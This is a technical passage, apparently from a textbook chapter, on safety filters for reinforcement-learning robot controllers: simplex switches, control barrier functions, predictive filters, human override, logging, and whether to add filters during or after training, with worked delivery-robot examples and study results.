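The simplest filter is the simplex switch, which chooses between the policy and a backup controller. For the robot, the backup controller applies the brakes fully. In each cycle, the filter predicts the state that would follow from the policy's command. If that state is in the safe set, the filter sends the command to the motors; otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Suppose the robot now has a sensor that reaches 5 metres. At 2 metres per second, the filter passes the policy's commands through until the obstacle is 1.2 metres away, then switches to full braking.

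Engineers can describe the safe set with a formula in advance, as above, or have the computer simulate the backup manoeuvre in every cycle and check that it ends somewhere safe. The formula needs almost no computing on the robot, but finding one for a machine with many joints can be intractable. Simulation needs less preparation and adapts more easily when the surroundings change, but it needs more computing power on board, and its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

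The F-16's system projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre over a digital terrain map and takes control if the path would meet the ground. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then aimed for the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

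A simplex switch depends on a backup manoeuvre that works and a safe place to end it. A pavement robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so its backup may be to fly in a circle. The switch also depends on an accurate model. Suppose the model is based on dry pavement, but the robot is moving at 2 metres per second on wet pavement. Braking begins 1 metre from an obstacle, but the robot needs about 1.67 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.26 metres per second.

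The switch can also alternate rapidly between the two controllers. The brakes slow the robot until the policy's command is safe again, the policy accelerates, and the brakes come back on. This wears out parts and makes the ride uncomfortable. A latched switch prevents this by keeping the backup controller in charge until the machine meets a separate release condition. The F-16's system, for example, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground.

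### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows the filter to intervene gradually. It is a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets $h$ fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. In each cycle, it solves

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) + k\,h(x) \ge 0$$

Here $U$ is the range of commands the machine can carry out, $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $k$ sets how early the filter starts changing commands. The solution is the permitted command closest to the policy's output.

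For the robot, let $u$ be its acceleration and leave out the delay to keep the arithmetic short. With $h = p - v^2/(2a)$, the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{k\,h}{v} - 1\right)$$

If $k = 1$ per second and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second, it may hold its speed but not accelerate when it is 3 metres from the obstacle. At the same speed, it must brake at 1 metre per second squared or harder at 2 metres, and at its maximum of 2 metres per second squared at 1 metre. If the policy is already braking at 1.5 metres per second squared when the obstacle is 2 metres away, the filter changes nothing. A larger $k$ makes the filter intervene later and more sharply.

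This optimization is small enough for a modest computer, but the engineers need a model of how commands change the state and a suitable $h$. The obvious choice, $h = p$, fails because its rate of change, $-v$, doesn't contain the acceleration, which is the quantity the filter adjusts.

An $h$ that assumes stronger brakes than the robot has is harder to notice. If the engineers design for 3 metres per second squared, the condition calls for braking at 2.5 at a distance of 1 metre and a speed of 2 metres per second. The real brakes deliver only 2, so the optimization has no solution. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig therefore warn in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) that barrier functions don't guarantee commands within the machine's limits. Hobbs and colleagues show that barrier functions can guarantee this if $h$ describes a control-invariant set and the engineers choose a compatible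 $k$. They still advise having a backup controller in case the computer finds no solution.

### Predictive filters

A predictive safety filter plans a whole sequence of commands. In its simplest form, it looks for commands $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ that solve

$$\min\; \|u_0 - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) + w_i, \quad x_i \in X, \quad u_i \in U, \quad x_H \in X_{\text{safe}}$$

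The function $f$ is the model of the machine, $X$ is the admissible set, and $w_i$ is the model's error. The constraints must hold for every error within a stated bound. The plan must also end in $X_{\text{safe}}$, a set in which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely, for example by keeping it still and away from traffic. The filter applies the first command and then plans again.

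This gives the robot more options than a single backup manoeuvre. A plan could steer around a person when there is too little room to stop. According to Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, however, predictive filters tend to need less preparation than other filters but more computing power during operation.

The excavator's planner follows paths and isn't a safety filter, but it gives a rough idea of how much computation planning during operation can require. For each decision, it tries 3,000 sequences of 30 steps in each of three rounds, or 270,000 predicted steps in total. This takes 7.6 milliseconds on average with a powerful onboard graphics processor, well within the 40-millisecond control cycle. A small delivery robot may not have the space or battery for such a processor unless its designers planned for one.

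If the computer finds no solution, it can follow the last safe plan to its end, as long as the surroundings still match the plan's assumptions. The plan may fail on a wet street if the bound on the model's error is too small, and the filter may reject almost every movement if the bound is too large.

The policy and the filter can also work against each other. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues turned on a filter for a small drone whose policy had been trained without one, the drone followed its intended path poorly. They attribute such behaviour to policies that keep issuing unsafe commands for the filter to correct. Training with the filter in place can reduce this behaviour.

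| Filter | What engineers must supply | Computing during operation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A backup controller and either a formula for the safe set or a simulator | Very low with a formula, moderate with simulation | Switches too late if the backup works less well than expected; alternates between controllers |
| Control barrier function | A model of how commands change the state, and a function that respects the machine's limits | A small optimization in each cycle | No solution if the function assumes too much of the brakes or motors |
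| Predictive filter | A model, a bound on its error, and a safe final state | A larger optimization in each cycle | No solution in time; errors beyond the bound |

None of these filters protects a person whom the sensors miss.

### A loader that balances on two wheels

In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) combined learned policies with physical protection on a John Deere 332G, a 5-tonne loader with a front bucket. The policies, trained in simulation, rock the real machine back and forth, swing it up onto its front wheels, drive it in that position and lower it again.

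They added a bar with a roller at the back to stop the loader from tipping backwards, and wheels on both sides of the bucket to protect the arm if the loader tipped forwards. These devices work even if the network, sensors or computer fails. They protect only the machine, so people have to keep clear.

Lorentz and colleagues left the safety bar and the bucket wheels out of the simulator's collision model so that the policy could not learn to lean on them. Their training results suggest this concern was realistic. Early in training, the policy steadied the machine on the underside of its rear, and they had to gradually increase a penalty to discourage this. If the collision model had included the safety bar, the policy could have learned to use it as another support and would then have loaded it on every run.

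The bucket wheels turned out to be useful. The policy was trained with the arm between 29 and 31 degrees and had no measurement of the angle. On the real machine, the loader swung up successfully in all 23 trials with the arm at 28 or 31 degrees. At 34 degrees, it tipped too far in 3 of 14 trials and the bucket touched the ground. If the angle made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of all three failures occurring in the 34-degree group, so the trial results alone are only moderate evidence that the angle matters. But Lorentz and colleagues also give a physical explanation, that a higher arm increases the machine's inertia and makes the swing harder to slow.

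Following the usual order of risk reduction, an engineer could first lock the arm at 31 degrees while the loader balances, which would remove this cause of failure. The bucket wheels limit the damage if the loader tips anyway. An instruction to keep the arm low would be the weakest of the three measures.

### Giving control back to a person

The loader also has a physical switch for autonomous mode, in which the computer replaces the signals from the driver's two electronic joysticks with its own. Lorentz and colleagues could therefore add a learned controller to a machine that already had a seat, manual controls and trained drivers. A delivery robot has none of these, so to let someone take over, its designers need a camera that shows enough of the street, a radio link, and a route from the operator's command to the motors that bypasses the policy. Adding them later can require a new antenna,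 wiring and motor controller.

The operator also needs time to react. If the video arrives 0.2 seconds late and the operator takes a second to respond, a robot moving at 1.81 metres per second travels about 2.2 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.8 metres while braking. The operator therefore has to spot the danger from at least 3 metres away. Manual override can rescue a robot stuck on a tram line, but the robot still needs an automatic brake in case a child steps out of a doorway.

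Designers can create that time. For the hypothetical Have Leash flight test, Hobbs and colleagues chose aircraft in which control passes to the safety pilot before the aircraft reaches the limits of what it can handle, so the pilot has room to recover. Lowering a pavement robot's speed limit whenever its operator is supervising several robots would have a similar effect.

Designers must also decide whether the operator can overrule the safety filter. In the F-16, the pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery, choose between two levels of protection, or turn the collision-avoidance system off. The system's high-level requirements are, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Putting non-interference ahead of collision prevention makes sense if pilots would otherwise switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably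 lead them to do so. The same order may not suit a delivery robot, because an F-16 pilot who switches the system off shares the danger, whereas a remote operator who switched off the filter to catch up on late deliveries would put pedestrians at risk. A safer arrangement might let the operator stop or slow the robot freely but require a second person to approve turning off the filter.

### Stopping safely and keeping a record

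An emergency stop must leave the machine in a safe state. On the delivery robot, cutting the power should also apply the brakes, which requires brakes that a spring closes when the current fails. If the brakes needed electricity to close, a stop button that disconnects the battery would leave the robot rolling, and on a slope it could speed up.

A balancing loader is even harder to stop. When Lorentz and colleagues stopped sending commands while the machine stood on its front wheels, it fell back onto four wheels with a severe impact and rocked back and forth. Their landing policy first drives the loader forward at full speed to bring the rear wheels down, then backward at full speed to soften the landing. An emergency stop that only cuts the commands could therefore damage the machine, but a gentle stop requires another learned policy and a working computer. A clamp that allowed only half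 speed would also rule out this landing. The team would need to decide which faults justify a hard drop and which the landing policy should handle, then build sensors that can distinguish them.

The F-16 system must record data about every automatic recovery. For the delivery robot, a useful record would include the sensor readings, the policy's proposed command, the command that reached the motors, the reason for any change the filter made, and the operator's actions. These entries need timestamps from synchronized clocks so that an investigator can tell whether the operator pressed stop before or after the robot began to turn.

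Engineers must log the proposed and applied commands separately. The excavator's learning program stores the applied command, after the clamp and the joint limits have altered it. This is right for learning how the machine responds, but those entries alone would not show how often the limits corrected the planner. If engineers build the policy and filter as one program with a single output, they may have to restructure the software to obtain both commands.

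Numerical data takes much less storage than video. Sixty values of 4 bytes each, recorded 20 times a second, take about 17 megabytes an hour, while a compressed video stream at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes an hour. The recorder also needs a small reserve of power to finish writing if a crash disconnects the battery, and a place in the chassis where the crash won't destroy it.

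## Adding a safety filter during training or afterwards

Engineers can switch on a safety filter while the policy is learning or add it after training. The filter blocks the same unsafe commands either way, but the policy learns different behaviour. The choice affects how well the machine does its job and what happens if the filter fails or someone turns it off.

### What the policy learns in each case

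Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator without a filter. It learns that the quickest way past a lamp post is to drive straight at it at 2 metres per second and swerve when it is 0.8 metres away. The engineers then add a simplex switch that brakes fully at 1.2 metres. The robot now slows down before it reaches the point where it learned to swerve, and it can alternate between the policy's acceleration and the filter's braking, which engineers call chattering. Because the policy is no longer learning, this can happen at every lamp post.

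If the filter is on during training, the robot loses time when it drives straight at a post, so the policy can learn to steer from 2 metres away and keep its speed. The policy doesn't need any information about the filter, because the filter is part of how the simulated world responds to commands.

However, training discourages only the interventions that cost reward. Suppose the robot has to stop in front of a customer's door. The policy can command the brakes itself, or it can command full speed and let the filter brake. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the command that the filter sends to the motors when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, then

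$$\phi(s,a_1) = \phi(s,a_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_1 \text{ and } a_2 \text{ lead to the same rewards and next states}$$

Training therefore does not steer the policy toward braking, and the policy may settle on full speed. It would then depend on the filter, without which the robot would hit the door.

A penalty on corrections can separate the two commands. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract an amount that grows with the square of the correction:

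$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a - \phi(s,a)\rVert^2$$

If the policy asks to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and the filter instead brakes at 2, the correction is 3. With a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1 on the squared correction, the penalty reduces the reward by 0.9. There would be no penalty if the policy had asked to brake at 2. Unlike a penalty for collisions, this one applies before anything has gone wrong.

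### Spacecraft docking with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues published an early controlled comparison in 2022. They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations. A seed determines the chance events in training, such as the network's starting coefficients, so using ten helps separate real effects from luck. The policies learned in simulation to balance a pendulum or to dock a small spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They were trained with either PPO, which learns only from actions its current policy has just taken, or SAC, which reuses older data and is designed to try a wider range of actions.

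In the docking task, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second, and arriving any faster counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. A policy can still crash with the filter on, because the filter's limit at 20 metres is slightly higher than the maximum speed for a successful docking.

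Policies depended on the filter most clearly in one PPO set-up for two-dimensional docking, where the filter simulated a backup manoeuvre in every cycle. Policies trained with this filter and no penalty for its interventions succeeded in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. When Hamilton and colleagues penalized interventions during training, success fell to 73% with the filter on and rose to 46% with it off. In three-dimensional docking, the penalized policies showed no dependence on the filter, succeeding in 89% of tests with it and 92% without it. The PPO pendulum policies trained with the filter succeeded in every test, whether the filter was on or off and whether or not interventions had been penalized.

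Each of these figures is an average over ten policies, and some policies became dependent on the filter while others trained in the same way didn't. A team that trains a single policy can find out whether it depends on the filter only by testing it with the filter off, and the team should run that test in simulation.

A controller can also have a high success rate and still depend on its safety filter. The table gives Hamilton and colleagues' results for PPO in two-dimensional docking with another filter, a simplex switch that uses a safe set calculated in advance. The step counts are averages per mission.

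| Training | Success with filter | Steps the filter corrected | Success without filter | Steps over the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 269 of 451 | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 1 of 763 | 68% | 1 of 759 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 242 of 349 | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88% | 1 of 710 | 89% | 1 of 703 |
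| Filter, corrected commands recorded | 0% | 371 of 371 | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The policies trained with the filter and no penalty relied on the filter, even though removing it lowered their success rate by only 2 percentage points. The filter had been correcting more than two-thirds of their commands, and without it they broke the speed limit for about two-thirds of the mission. Adding the penalty almost eliminated both problems, but the missions took about twice as long.

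None of the policies in the last row ever docked. Their training program recorded the filter's command as if the policy had chosen it, which might seem a good way to teach the policy to copy the filter. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the filter's interventions near the limits kept the policy from exploring alternatives. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms like PPO have to record the policy's own proposal, because they learn from what the current policy chose.

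Across all the experiments, training with a penalty for violations and no filter was consistently among the best methods, and Hamilton and colleagues rank it first overall. Training with a filter and a penalty for interventions came second, but with PPO it often did better than the first method. In the table, it succeeded in 89% of tests run without the filter, compared with 68% for the first method. It did less well with SAC, but agents trained with SAC almost never docked under any method, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the docking reward had been designed for PPO. The overall ranking is therefore a weak guide for a team that has already chosen PPO.

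### Training a drone with its filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about filtered training. They used PPO to train a simulated palm-sized drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, with a predictive filter enforcing limits on its position, speed and tilt. The drone earned up to 1 point at each of 250 steps, depending on how closely it followed the path. They trained each version with five random seeds and tested it from 100 starting points.

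| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

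Adding the filter after training reduced the return from 222.1 to 200.2, as the top row shows. The motor commands also changed more than twice as sharply from step to step as they did after filtered training with a correction weight of 1. Filtered training raised the return to 214.1, but that policy's return was only 31.2 without its filter.

The filter cut training violations from 82.8% to 0.22%, but the task made the unfiltered figure unusually high. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the position limits 5% inside the figure of eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. The remaining 0.22% occurred because they let the filter exceed its limits slightly, with a penalty, whenever it could not find a plan that met them all.

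The filtered policies also had an advantage besides the filter. They started every training run from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan, while the ordinary policies sometimes started in states from which no command could keep them within the limits. Hamilton and colleagues had criticized this kind of comparison two years earlier. When they tried to replicate published results on safe RL, they found that some studies had given only the safe method easier starting conditions or better-tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared when they corrected for these differences. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their changes separately and found that safe starting states alone significantly improved the return, so the filter doesn't explain the whole difference.

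Filtered training also took longer per step, because the computer had to solve the filter's optimization each time. A step took 11.6 milliseconds with the filter and 2.3 without it, about five times as long. But training with the filter and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200, which implies about twice the computing time to reach that level. The difference could be smaller in a more detailed simulator. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues included the drone's internal software, the simulation became slower and the filter added only about 14% to the time per step.

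They then flew the policies on a real drone, five times each, always with the filter on. The maximum return was 375. The plain baseline averaged 263.5, a baseline trained with a penalty for violations averaged 311.7, and the best version with filtered training averaged 316.1. The penalty alone accounted for 92% of the improvement, and the remaining 4.4 points could be due to chance with only five flights per version. The flights are good evidence that training should account for a policy's limits before it is deployed with a filter, but only weak evidence that the filter has to be part of training.

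The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the real drone. The researchers measured model errors as large as 0.127, but they treated many of the large errors as outliers and gave the filter a bound of 0.052. Some real errors could therefore exceed the bound.

### Why the two studies rank training methods differently

Hamilton and colleagues prefer training with penalties and no filter, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend training with a filter. They disagree mainly because Hamilton and colleagues remove the filter before ranking the policies, whereas Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues keep it on.

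Swapping the two rules reverses both conclusions. With the filter removed, the best drone policies had trained with no filter and a violation penalty of 0.01, and they scored 229.0. With the filter kept, the docking policies in the table that had trained with a filter, with their own proposals recorded, succeeded in 85% or 88% of tests, compared with 60% or 67% for those trained without one. Both sets of results therefore show that filtered training tends to help if the filter stays but can leave a policy unable to work without it.

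A team can decide before training whether the filter will stay in place afterwards, but it also has to plan for faults. Suppose the delivery robot's filter runs on a separate computer that fails. The policy's dependence on the filter could cause a collision if the policy keeps driving alone, but does little harm if the failure automatically applies the brakes.

The drone results suggest that the correction penalty makes a filter failure less damaging with little loss of return. Raising the correction weight from 1 to 10 reduced the filtered return by only 3.4 points, or 1.6%, and the average return without the filter was just as high. However, individual results without the filter varied widely and every policy still broke some limits, so the penalty doesn't replace the filter.

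### Training with a filter in order to remove it

Some machines can't easily run a filter after training. A walking humanoid, for example, has little computing power to spare, and noisy estimates of its position can cause the filter to make errors. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) therefore use a filter only in the simulator and try to train a policy that no longer needs it. They combine a control barrier function with a penalty when the policy proposes an unsafe command. For a simple safety rule, a short formula gives the corrected command, so they can run the filter in 4,096 simulated environments at once without solving an optimization problem in each.

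They first tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a flat world with obstacles. In 1,000 random layouts, policies trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter on and 92.7% without it. Policies trained with the filter alone succeeded 98.8% of the time with it on and 38.7% without it. A policy trained with neither reached 51.4%, so training with only a filter and then removing it was worse than never using one.

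The penalty accounted for most of this success. A policy trained with the penalty and no filter succeeded in 91.9% of layouts, which is too close to the combination's 92.7% to show that the filter helped. The combination had a clearer advantage when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement in training, with a success rate of 91.7% against 87.6% for the penalty alone. They don't report repeating the training, so part of that difference could come from chance variation between training runs.

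Without the filter, even the combined method failed in 7.3% of layouts, compared with 1.0% with the filter. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe their policies as having internalized safety.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid, with no filter running. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations show that such a policy can work on real hardware. But Yang and colleagues don't report how many attempts the robot made, so we can't calculate a failure rate. They also didn't test a humanoid trained with the penalty alone, so we can't separate the filter's effect from the penalty's on hardware.

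### When a filter costs no performance in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) answers one objection to filtered training by proving that a policy can learn the best behaviour without experiencing the full range of actions. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe command with a safe one and leaves safe commands unchanged. A command is safe if it keeps the machine inside its largest control-invariant set.

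Let $V_{\text{filter}}$ be the highest average return that any policy can earn when its commands pass through this filter, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the highest that any policy can earn while using only safe commands. The argument has two parts. The filter never alters a safe command, so the best safe policy earns exactly the same return with the filter on, and

$$V_{\text{filter}} \ge V_{\text{safe}}$$

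But whatever a policy proposes, only safe commands reach the motors. The policy and filter together therefore behave like some safe policy, and can't do better than the best one:

$$V_{\text{filter}} \le V_{\text{safe}}$$

The best filtered return must equal the best safe return. Oh and colleagues also show that every training run stays safe, and that a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter on. If training gets within a small margin of the best filtered return, the policy with its filter is within the same margin of the best safe return.

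The proof makes demanding assumptions: a perfect filter exists, every training run starts in the safe set, neither the reward nor the way the machine responds changes over time, and the same filter stays on after training. The benchmark is the best policy that never takes an unsafe action, so a policy that takes risks could still earn more. The result covers what training can eventually reach, but not how long that will take.

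A cautious filter violates the first assumption. If the delivery robot's filter always assumes wet pavement, it limits the robot to 1.43 metres per second instead of 1.81, and trips on dry days take about 27% longer no matter how well the policy learns. A more accurate estimate of the braking force might improve performance more than further training would.

The theorem also allows a policy to depend completely on the filter. A policy that always commands full speed can be optimal if the filter happens to turn each unsafe command into the best safe one. Penalizing corrections rules this out without changing the best achievable return, because the best safe policy never needs correcting. This argument assumes a perfect filter and unlimited training, however, and in the drone experiment, raising the correction weight from 1 to 100 reduced the filtered return from 214.1 to 202.4.

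Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They trained each method with five random seeds. One filter simulated each command followed by a learned backup manoeuvre, and allowed the command only if the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car committed no violations in 100,000 training steps on the first task or 150,000 on the second. Another filter needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe. Errors in that estimate let some violations through, but fewer than in training without a filter.

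The filtered policies matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered ones on both tasks. On the circle task, the simulating filter made learning much faster, probably because the fastest path runs close to the wall and unfiltered learners kept crossing it. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the tests are encouraging evidence that approximate filters can work too. The tests don't cover a filter that mispredicts how a real car will move, for example when its wheels slip.

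### What a filter allows the policy to try

A filter can improve performance by making risky behaviour safe to explore. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose each command and how long to hold it before sending another. Longer intervals save computing power and radio traffic, but the machine can't respond to new measurements until the interval ends. Their filter predicts where the machine will be at the end of the proposed interval. If the prediction exceeds a safety threshold, a conventional backup controller takes over and uses the shortest permitted interval.

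When Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and the penalty for triggering it, the average interval between updates fell on all three simulated machines. It dropped from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The filtered policies could therefore wait 1.27 to 1.84 times as long before updating. The researchers also replaced the filter with a soft penalty whose size adjusted during training. Those policies had intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the filtered ones, and on the drone they broke the safety limit at a rate of about 35%.

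These results come from only three seeds per machine. Haroon and colleagues removed the filter and its penalty together, so the results can't separate the effects of the two. They also don't show what would happen if engineers added the same filter to a finished policy. The results suggest that a hard limit lets a policy attempt long intervals that a soft penalty discourages, but only for keeping a machine steady around a known position, the only task the method covers.

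A more complex simulated drone, which moves in three dimensions, was an exception. Its average interval was about 0.310 seconds without the filter and penalty and 0.302 seconds with them, although it tilted roughly twice as much without them. A soft penalty worked as well as the filter and caused no violations. Haroon and colleagues used SAC for this drone and suggest that the algorithm's tendency to explore kept the policy away from the limit.

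The choice of algorithm complicates the comparison with the docking study. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC from training with a filter. Haroon and colleagues found that PPO failed on the pendulum, with a best average interval of about 0.09 seconds. They attribute this to rare but very large penalties, which an algorithm can learn from more easily if it reuses old data. An algorithm that did well in either study may therefore not suit a different reward.

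### The same filter, added early or late

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of when to add a safety filter. It uses a simulated game between two four-legged robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the game policy with that filter on, without any penalty when the filter intervened, and kept the filter on after training.

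For comparison, they trained policies with four other ways of discouraging violations, and tested each with and without the same filter added afterwards. Every method used five seeds and played 31,200 games against the others. In the table, a game counts as safe if the robot itself commits no violation.

| Training | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added later | Games won, no filter | Games won, filter added later |
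|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 75.9% | 89.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Limit on expected violations, enforced at each update | 65.3% | 84.3% | 37.6% | 40.5% |
| Limit on expected violations, with an adaptive penalty | 69.1% | 91.5% | 37.2% | 44.6% |

The policy trained with the filter played safely in 90.0% of its games and won 76.5%. Adding the filter after training made the other policies almost as safe, and in one case slightly safer, but never raised the win rate by more than 7.4 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves in some situations, so the filter repeatedly interrupted their play. The policy trained with the filter learned feints and sudden turns earlier, perhaps because the filter did much of the work of keeping it upright.

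Late filtering did more harm in a second version of the game, in which one robot attacked and the other defended. It reduced the win rate of three of the four methods, in the worst case from 68.1% to 46.0%. It was also less effective for safety, with safety rates between 69.1% and 76.6%, compared with 87.9% for the policy trained with the filter. Late filtering can therefore replace early filtering well on one task but poorly on another, even with the same kind of robot.

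This comparison is stronger than the earlier ones because the late and early versions used the same filter, network design and training schedule. It is still imperfect because the four comparison methods also discouraged violations during training in different ways. A competitive game may also exaggerate the benefit, because an opponent can exploit a robot that keeps stopping near the edge of the field, whereas most pedestrians will walk around a hesitant delivery robot.

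Wu and colleagues prove that perfect filters leave neither player open to exploitation if both stick to safe moves, but their learned filter was imperfect. In hardware tests, a robot trained with this filter played a human for ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It achieved its goal in seven rounds in each role, and committed violations in two rounds as attacker and one as defender. The best of the four comparison policies succeeded in five and six rounds respectively. These differences are small for ten trials per role, and none of the comparison robots had a filter, so the tests don't show whether adding a filter during training is better than adding it afterwards.

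### Repairing a finished policy

Sometimes a team can't retrain the policy, for example because the controller's supplier won't reveal the network. *MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to correct such a policy while it runs, using only its inputs and outputs.

The method first runs the finished policy many times, with random noise added to its commands because a well-trained policy might otherwise produce too few unsafe runs to learn from. Each run gets a satisfaction value for the safety rule, and the value is negative if the run broke the rule. A small neural network $M(s,a)$ then learns to predict that value from a state and a command.

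During operation, the network checks each proposed command. If the predicted value is below a threshold $\psi_{\text{thres}}$, the program looks for a small change $p$ that solves

$$\min_{p}\; \big(M(s, a+p) - \psi_{\max}\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi_{\text{thres}} \le M(s, a+p) \le \psi_{\max}$$

The upper value $\psi_{\max}$ stops the program from choosing the most cautious command available, which for a delivery robot might be never to move.

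Wang and colleagues tested the method on five systems with eight safety rules and ten controllers, in more than 300 runs. They report that it helped controllers complete their tasks within the safety rules more often, and did so more reliably than a common existing method for correcting actions. They compared only methods that act on finished policies, so the results don't show how much performance a team gives up by not training with a filter.

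The correction depends on a learned prediction, so it can't offer the guarantee that a filter based on an accurate model of the machine can. The way the network learns also makes it hard to tell which command caused a failure. If a delivery robot drives correctly for 949 steps and comes too close to someone at step 950, every command in that run receives the same negative value, including those from an empty street. With enough runs, harmless commands should also appear in many safe runs, so their values average out, but rare situations will have few runs to average.

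The data also describe only one policy. If the supplier updates the controller, the team should collect new data and retrain the predictor, because the same command may now lead to a different outcome.

The method could also prevent full braking in an emergency. To avoid extreme commands, it keeps each repaired command within two standard deviations of the average in the training data. Suppose the delivery robot's acceleration in that data averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared. A repaired command could then slow the robot by no more than 1 metre per second squared, although its brakes can deliver 2. From 2 metres per second, the robot would need 2 metres to stop, twice the distance it needs at full braking.

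## Choosing the simulator and the conditions for training

Training in simulation can prepare a policy only for conditions that the simulator includes. If every simulated pavement is dry, a policy that leaves extra room for braking earns no more reward than one that doesn't. The team chooses the simulator and its conditions before the first training run, and a mistake in those choices may go unnoticed until the real machine crashes.

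### What the simulator has to contain

The simulator has to model the forces that matter to the task. *Learning to Capture Rocks using an Excavator* (2025) reports that an earlier policy for digging up rigid objects often failed in deployment because its simulator had no soil forces. A more detailed method reproduces excavation forces with an error of 10% to 25%.

Delays also matter, and in hydraulic machines they are large and irregular. To model their loader's drive, Lorentz and colleagues drove the real machine back and forth for 1.5 hours with varied commands. They then trained a small neural network to predict the wheel speed 0.02 seconds ahead from the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and speeds. They modeled the rest of the machine more simply, representing its body as a box based on measurements from a tape measure and truck scales. They also added random errors to the simulated sensor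 readings, because controllers trained without them did not work reliably on the real loader.

The starting states determine what the policy practises. One of the loader's policies takes over in mid-swing and catches the machine on its front wheels. Lorentz and colleagues started some of its training runs near balance and others in mid-swing, at roughly the angle and speed it would meet in use. If every run had started near balance, the policy would have had little practice at catching the machine.

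The frequency of rare events is harder to set. Suppose a child steps out of a doorway on one delivery in 10,000, and a robot at full speed always hits the child. With a collision penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 0.01 per delivery. If slowing down at doorways reduces the reward by 0.5 per delivery, the policy won't slow down. If the simulator makes the event 100 times as common, the expected penalty rises to 1 and the policy slows down. The team can change the policy's behaviour this way without changing the reward, but it has to divide the simulated rate of these collisions by 100 to estimate the real one.

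A simulator can also permit behaviour that would wreck the real machine. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to jump from a ramp onto a staircase. If the simulated robot approached too slowly, its rear wheel hit the front edge of the stairs and the robot carried on. On the real robot, the same impact burst tyres and broke rims and even carbon frames.

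### From an operating domain to a list of conditions

An operating domain such as "city pavements in dry or wet weather" is too vague for a simulator. Engineers have to translate each part of it into quantities that the simulator can vary, and keep some conditions out of training so that they can test the policy on something new. For the delivery robot, part of the list might look like this:

| Operating domain | Conditions in training | Conditions kept for testing |
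|---|---|---|
| Dry and wet pavement | Braking between 1.2 and 2 m/s² | A wet patch halfway through a stop |
| Empty or carrying a meal | Total weight between 35 and 40 kg | The heaviest load, placed off-centre |
| Daylight and dusk | Distance errors up to 0.2 m, delays up to 0.1 s | The largest error together with the longest delay |
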